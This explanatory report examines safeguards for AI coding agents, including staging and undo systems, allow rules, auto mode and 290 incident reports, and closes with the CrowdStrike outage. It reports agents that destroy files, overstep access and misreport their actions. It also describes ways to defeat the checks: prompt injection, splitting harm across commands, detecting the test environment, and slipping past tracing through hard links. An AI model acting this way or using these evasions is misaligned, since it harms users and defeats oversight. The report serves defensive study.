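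Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would use the list of changes. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command has a destructive side effect, such as a code formatter that also deletes documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the files in 8.

In the other 3, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The researchers count these cases as correctable by the user, since the real files were still intact, but no user took part in the test. People in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and they might also approve harmful file changes, although a list of changed files is much easier to judge than a command.

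A second test measured prompts on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| | Prompts per task | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 99% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 98% |
| Codex | 0.4 | 100% |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 2.2 | 75% |

YoloFS doesn't prompt for work inside the project, because the user can still reject the result. Outside the project, it asks about a path, and the answer covers any command that touches that path. Codex matched its prompt count by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when one had to leave the sandbox. The count includes only prompts that the agent has to wait for, not the final review. Part of the reduction therefore comes from moving decisions to the end, when the user has one longer list to read.

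### Judging before the commit or undoing afterwards

Wu and colleagues also ran YoloFS inside Claude Code on their two benchmarks. The fairest comparison is with Caper inside Claude Code, since both used the same agent. On the twin benchmark, 35.3% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 6.9% with Caper. The agent safely finished 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS and 40.2% with Caper.

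Whether a dangerous task ended in harm depended almost entirely on whether the agent chose to undo something. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, 3 of the 66 in which it undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the judgment has to come before the commit and from outside the agent. Their test can't separate the effects of these two conditions, because Caper differs from YoloFS in both. The agent may have failed to undo the damage because it was judging a command it had just decided to run, and a separate model reviewing the staged changes might have caught most of it. The researchers also ran YoloFS without blocking anything and counted whatever the agent left staged as the outcome. This left out the permission prompts and the user's final review, two of the system's main protections.

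On SABER, harm remained in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials, which nobody can take back once an agent has sent them. That explains why undoing actions can't prevent every harm, but it fits the results for each type of harm poorly. Harm in tasks about leaks was a little lower with YoloFS than with no approval, at 23.9% against 27.2%. The largest rise was in tasks about destroying files, from 14.9% to 27.7%, although staging can reverse that kind of harm. The overall difference may be due to chance, given the sample sizes, or to the different harnesses used in the two runs.

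Undoing can be incomplete even for local files. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's workspace to an earlier point but does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to the state of programs outside the workspace. If the workspace is a `git` repository, the system also leaves the `git` history unchanged, so a rewind can restore the files while the agent's commits remain.

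### Effects that leave the machine

Caper avoids outside effects by switching off the network. This suits a benchmark better than everyday work, where an agent may need to install packages, push code or update tickets. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved package servers, because a rollback removes whatever those servers send to the container. They also suggest routing requests to a proxy that records them and returns a placeholder, so that the attempt appears in the effects report but nothing is sent out.

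A placeholder changes the rest of the run. If a script queries a server for the number of records to delete and receives a dummy reply, the recorded effects may be very different from the real ones. *ShellVis* (2026), on a tool for writing shell scripts, discusses an alternative for effects that a sandbox can't simulate. The tool would stop the script, show the user the intended effect, and let the user approve it or type in the expected reply. This would make the run more realistic, but it would also require the human prompt that automatic checking was supposed to remove.

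Another option is to delay outside effects until the end of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a team chat message that may include the key. As with the customer file and the bug report, each step is acceptable by itself. The Cordon system holds the message in an outbox, tracks which results came from which sources, and checks the whole chain before it releases anything.

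In tests on 45 workflows that each led to a violation, Cordon stopped all 45 before release, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers wrote the stand-ins themselves, so the real products may perform differently. Cordon restored local files in a median of 4 milliseconds. For messages already sent, it can only keep records that help people repair the damage. The outbox works only if later steps don't depend on a reply. For example, an agent that has to open a support ticket and then quote its number can't continue until the ticket exists.

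### Judges, repetitions and attackers

The judging model's verdict can change from one run to the next. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once per system, so the confidence intervals don't show how much a repeat would differ. SABER's scoring also relies partly on a model, which can misread a run in the same way as the approver. The twin benchmark avoids this scoring problem but not the variation between runs.

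*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a written policy instead of a model to decide whether to allow a command. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, much as Caper does, translates the system calls into a few basic actions such as "copy" and "upload", and applies fixed rules to them. Tether also labels files as sensitive and passes the label on with every copy. If an agent uploads a status report, then copies a confidential inventory into the same file and issues the identical upload command again, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

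In its own tests, Tether stopped every attack that its rules could describe, with few false alarms. Some of these occurred when a program opened a confidential file while searching a folder, because system calls don't show whether the program used the contents. Rules of this kind could not cover a sizeable minority of the recorded runs, including some where an agent put harmful code into a file it was allowed to edit. Judging such an edit requires understanding the code and the user's aim.

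The remaining limit is that Caper's tests didn't include a determined opponent. An attacker who knew about Caper could write a program that detects the test environment or delays its harm, split the damage among several commands that each look innocent, or put text in a command's output to mislead the approving model. Wu and colleagues tell the model to treat everything in the effects report as evidence and never as instructions, but they didn't test how well this works against someone trying to defeat it.

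Sistla and colleagues tested Tether against a hostile agent. The agent got past early versions through gaps in the tracing, one of which involved hard links (second names for the same file). The researchers closed each gap, and the agent failed in the final round.

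## Rules in everyday use and in incident reports

Researchers chose the rules and commands in the tests described so far. Everyday users write their own rules, often in the middle of other work, and many of these rules restrict almost nothing.

### What users allow

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is equivalent to `Bash(python *)`. Anthropic considers these interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

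Anthropic doesn't spell out whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The two readings give quite different pictures:

| Base of the 5% and 43% | Active users whose rules allow nearly anything | Rule writers whose rules allow nearly anything |
|---|---|---|
| All active users | 48% | 97% |
| Users who had written a rule | About 24% | 48% |

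The first reading seems more likely, because 5 and 43 add up to almost 49.5, but that could be a coincidence. If the first reading is right, hardly anyone who writes shell rules uses only narrow ones. Even on the second reading, about a quarter of active users have pre-approved nearly any command. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts without needing a rule, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

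These figures describe the rules people actually write, so they are relevant to the claim that checks on form let consequential actions through. They don't show that every text rule is weak. A rule for `gh pr view` does what it appears to do, whereas a rule for `python` looks like a restriction but lets the agent do nearly anything the user could.

The 97% approval rate for prompts is weak evidence by itself that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve at least 97% of commands if 3% or fewer were dangerous. Testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is better evidence. By contrast, users reject 39% of plans.

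### How a narrow rule becomes a broad one

Users often create a rule by answering a permission prompt about one command, and the harness determines how much the saved rule covers. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses a dictionary of about 130 entries that records how many words identify a command. As *Harness Engineering* explains, the entry for `git` is two, so choosing "always allow" for one commit saves the rule `git commit *`. A language model generated the dictionary, and a wrong entry would make every saved rule for that program too broad or too narrow.

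When a rule approves commands by their first words, no fixed number of words suits every program. *Claude Code (Part 4)* describes a case from early 2026 in which its writer chose "don't ask again" for a command that used PowerShell, and Claude Code saved the rule `Bash(pwsh:*)`. PowerShell is itself a shell, so that one answer pre-approved every PowerShell command in the project.

Narrow rules are also hard to use because agents seldom write the same text twice. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex wrote a script to check that the file existed, change the word with `sed -i` (which edits a file in place) and search for the result. It offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, which would have allowed in-place edits to any file. A rule for the exact script would have been useless, since Codex would probably never write that script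 again.

Suppose an agent runs 200 short Python scripts in a week, each with different text. With exact rules, the user would still get all 200 prompts. The rule `Bash(python *)` would remove them all, so someone who wants fewer prompts will choose it.

Even users who try to be specific may choose broad patterns. *Stop asking me* (2026) recounts a first attempt that listed one pattern per program, including `Bash(git:*)` and `Bash(gcloud:*)`, and calls this the granular approach that doesn't work. But these patterns already covered some of the most damaging commands a developer can run, since `git` can overwrite a team's shared history and `gcloud` controls an organisation's servers and storage on Google's cloud.

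False rejects push users the same way. Several of the complaints that Zhong and colleagues collected concern narrow rules that failed to match:

- A saved rule for `find` didn't cover commands that passed the results to another program.
- An editor extension put a change of folder in front of every command, so the user's rules stopped matching.
- Claude Code ignored some rules because of errors in how it handled file paths, and the repeated prompts pushed users towards the setting that skips all permission checks.

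Users often have reason to widen their rules and almost none to narrow them, because a rule that is too narrow interrupts them with an approval prompt within minutes, while one that is too broad may never cause a visible problem.

Old rules also pile up when people leave them in place after the reason for them has passed. Apache Magpie, an open-source framework, includes a tool for auditing allow lists because the lists "drift over time". Its documentation warns about patterns such as `Bash(bash *)`, `Bash(uv run *)` and `Bash(gh api *)`, which amount to allowing any code, and notes that people easily add them for a short-lived reason.

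Claude Code limits this for file edits by ending their approvals with the session. Shell rules outlast the session, however, and according to Anthropic, approving one compound command can save up to five of them. Claude Code writes these rules to a personal settings file that `git` ignores by default, so colleagues who review the project's shared settings won't see them. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they take effect again when the user leaves that mode.

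### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

The first scale measured severity. A reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, production-level harm such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm scored 10. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate harm the user had requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

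At severity 7 or higher, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involved serious unrequested harm, and the system flagged all 10. If it also flagged 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares would be 10 in 160 (about 6.3%) and 10 in 420 (about 2.4%), even though the two modes were equally safe.

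The system could plausibly flag harmless sessions more often in auto mode, for example because a blocked command looks suspicious in the record. Auto mode also lets an agent work longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong, so a per-command comparison might favour auto mode even more.

Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic recommends reviewing changes to important production systems by hand. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work on live systems, where serious harm is more likely however commands are approved.

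The grading model may also make auto mode's most common known mistake, which is to treat a vague remark as permission. It would then count some of the harm that auto mode let through as requested and leave that harm out of the 2.4%. It would make this mistake in manual sessions too, but the person approving actions is less likely to make the same errors as the model.

In the manual sessions, a user may have approved the harmful command, or an allow rule may have let it run without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't separate these cases, so the 6.3% can't show how much harm came from rules that approve commands by their form. The comparison points in the same direction as the tester study, but selection could explain much or all of the gap.

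### What 290 public reports contain

To find the causes of harm, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue pages, where users report bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws (11). They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

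Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack a product, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrated damage. The researchers read 100 reports themselves to define labels for causes and effects. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. The agent's agreement with the researchers on the first 100 is a weak test, because the definitions came from those reports. The manual review therefore matters more.

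A report could have several causes. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. In 147 reports, one of the harness's protections failed:

| Failure | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The shell escaped rules on built-in tools | 77 | The harness restricted its own tools for reading and writing files, but a shell command could do the same thing |
| The filter was blind to effects | 52 | The harness judged a command by its text and misjudged what it would do |
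| The sandbox didn't fit the work | 41 | The sandbox blocked legitimate work, or allowed damage inside its boundary |

The three counts add up to 170, so some reports had more than one of these failures. Most of the failures came from checks on form. The rules on built-in tools were often meant to restrict effects, as in "don't read this file", but the harness applied them to only one way of reading the file.

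The 41 sandbox failures show that limits on effects also fail in use. Sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors, and users who had to keep rerunning commands outside the sandbox sometimes switched it off. In 130 of the 290 reports, many of which are also counted in the table, the harness's fixed policy was too permissive or too strict for the task. Strict policies led some users to remove protections. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

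Some of the individual reports are real cases of the `make clean` problem. In one, Claude Code's shell lost track of the current folder after a user interrupted it. The agent then ran `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder. The command was correct for the folder of build files the agent thought it was in, but it ran in the project's main folder.

In another report, an agent moved documents by copying them and then deleting the originals, a normal way to move files. But the documents were in Apple's online storage and the files on the disk were empty placeholders, so the agent copied only the placeholders and destroyed 110 legal documents when it deleted the originals. A checker comparing the copies with the originals on the disk would have found them identical, so even a record of the immediate effects could have been misleading unless it noted that the files were empty.

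Other reports involve deliberate evasion. Attackers have hidden instructions for agents in project files, web pages and GitHub issues, and have used command arguments that make an apparently harmless program write files or run code. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 reports.

Where reports gave enough information, 40% of cases ended in unrecoverable loss. In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it misreported what it had done. A user who relies on the agent's own summary would often miss the damage, so the harness needs its own record of what changed.

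### What public complaints can't measure

The 290 reports show how these failures happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many commands ran without a problem or how many failures went unreported.

Suppose a million people each ran 1,000 agent commands during the period. If the 52 reports of effect-blind filters covered every such failure, the rate was one failure per 19 million commands. If people reported only one failure in 10,000, the rate was one per 1,900. The reports are consistent with both rates, but an allow rule could be sensible at the first and reckless at the second.

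The proportions within the collection are also unreliable estimates of ordinary use. People complain publicly about losing their work but rarely about a needless prompt, so the collection probably underrepresents false rejects. It also underrepresents harm that nobody notices, because someone who never notices a stolen password can't report it. In the reports where the information was available, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. Zhong and colleagues found that security researchers had reported the cases in which the affected user remained unaware.

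The collection also cannot be used to rank products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports, Codex in 61 and Cursor in 37, but these counts partly reflect how many people use each product and where its users discuss bugs. A product with a busy public issue page will have more reports than an equally dangerous one whose users write to a private support desk.

### Read-only access and old branches

Some failures never become public because a check catches them or the company handles them internally. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees requested read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role (a named bundle of permissions) that would have given full administrative control over the account. Auto mode compared the request with the role and blocked the action.

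The commands to assign a harmless role and a dangerous one differ only in the role's name. A text rule that allowed any role assignment would have accepted both. A rule that listed acceptable roles by name would have caught the mistake, but only if someone had looked up what each role allows and kept the list current.

Watching the command run might not have helped, because it immediately adds only an entry to a list of permissions, without deleting anything or sending data. Any harm would come later, if the new holder made a mistake or someone stole the holder's password. To recognise the danger, a checker needs to know what the role permits and what the user asked for. Here both were apparent from the text of the role's name and the request.

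The example shows that a model judging effects from text can catch a mistake that a broad text rule would miss. But it is one of three successes that Anthropic selected to illustrate its product, so it can't be used to estimate how often auto mode misses such mistakes.

An example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log is harder to judge. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a `git` repository, and developers usually have local branches on their own machines and remote ones that the team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

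Each step looks routine, since listing branches changes nothing and developers often delete branches after finishing the work on them. A user with the rule `Bash(git *)` would have seen no prompt. But the user may have wanted to delete only local branches, and deleting the shared ones could have destroyed colleagues' work.

Even if a trial run listed every branch the command would delete, the checker would still have to decide what the user meant by "old" and whether "branches" included the shared ones. Anthropic says auto mode should block the deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. But in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, which included deleting branches, auto mode often let unauthorised deletions through.

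Asking the user "local branches only, or the shared ones too?" would take a few seconds and resolve most of the uncertainty. The question is a small part of a full plan review, and asking it takes far less work than finding everyone who might still need each branch. If the agent submitted its plan before acting, the user would also have a chance to notice the word "remote".

### CrowdStrike's content file

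Pre-approval by form also causes failures where no AI agent is involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon security software has a sensor that runs on customers' machines and monitors them for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It shipped new code as a new version of the sensor, and it sent out content files, which contained patterns for the existing code to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the two went through different checks:

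| | New code | New content file |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automated and manual tests of many kinds | An automatic validator, after an earlier stress test of the type of pattern |
| Release | In stages, starting with CrowdStrike's own machines and then early adopters | No staged release |
| Customers' choice | Could stay one or two versions behind | Little control |

CrowdStrike thus had an approved class defined by the kind of file. Content files could go out after a light check because, in the company's words, they contain configuration data and are "not code or a kernel driver". The check was also kept light so that the company could use these files to respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

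CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure back to a new type of pattern that the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a way for Windows programs to exchange data. CrowdStrike calls this a Template Type, which is unrelated to the templates that define approved classes. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

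The error stayed hidden for almost five months because the tests and the first four patterns of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a particular value there. The validator checked the file against the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and passed it. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it accessed memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

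CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to the technology news site The Stack.

This failure closely matches the state-dependence proof. The same content file would have been harmless if the sensor had supplied 21 values. The validator compared the file with a definition that didn't match the sensor's code, so it lacked the information it needed, and reading the file more carefully would not have helped.

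Past success was misleading too. CrowdStrike lists four earlier successful releases among its reasons for trusting the new patterns. Four successes are little evidence, because if each release had a 50% chance of failing, four in a row would still succeed about 6% of the time. The four releases belonged to the same approved class as the new pattern, but none used the 21st field, so none could have triggered this fault.

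CrowdStrike's repairs include better checks on form. The compiler now confirms that the number of inputs is right, and the company changed the validator to reject patterns that use more fields than the sensor supplies. CrowdStrike also added a limit inside the sensor that stops it from reading past the end of the list of inputs. Like a sandbox boundary, this limit rules out one harmful effect, whatever the content file contains.

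Other repairs check effects. CrowdStrike now tests each new pattern in the part of the sensor that interprets it, and releases content in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger ones. Between stages, it waits and examines data from the machines that already have the update.

Checking the file's effects would have taken little effort, because the harm occurred immediately on the machine that received it. Loading the file on one Windows computer and triggering the relevant kind of event would very probably have revealed the crash within minutes. The main drawback of staged release is that machines in the later groups go without the new protection while the company watches the earlier ones. Customers can now choose where and when content updates arrive, so they can try a new file on a few test machines before it reaches the servers they depend on.
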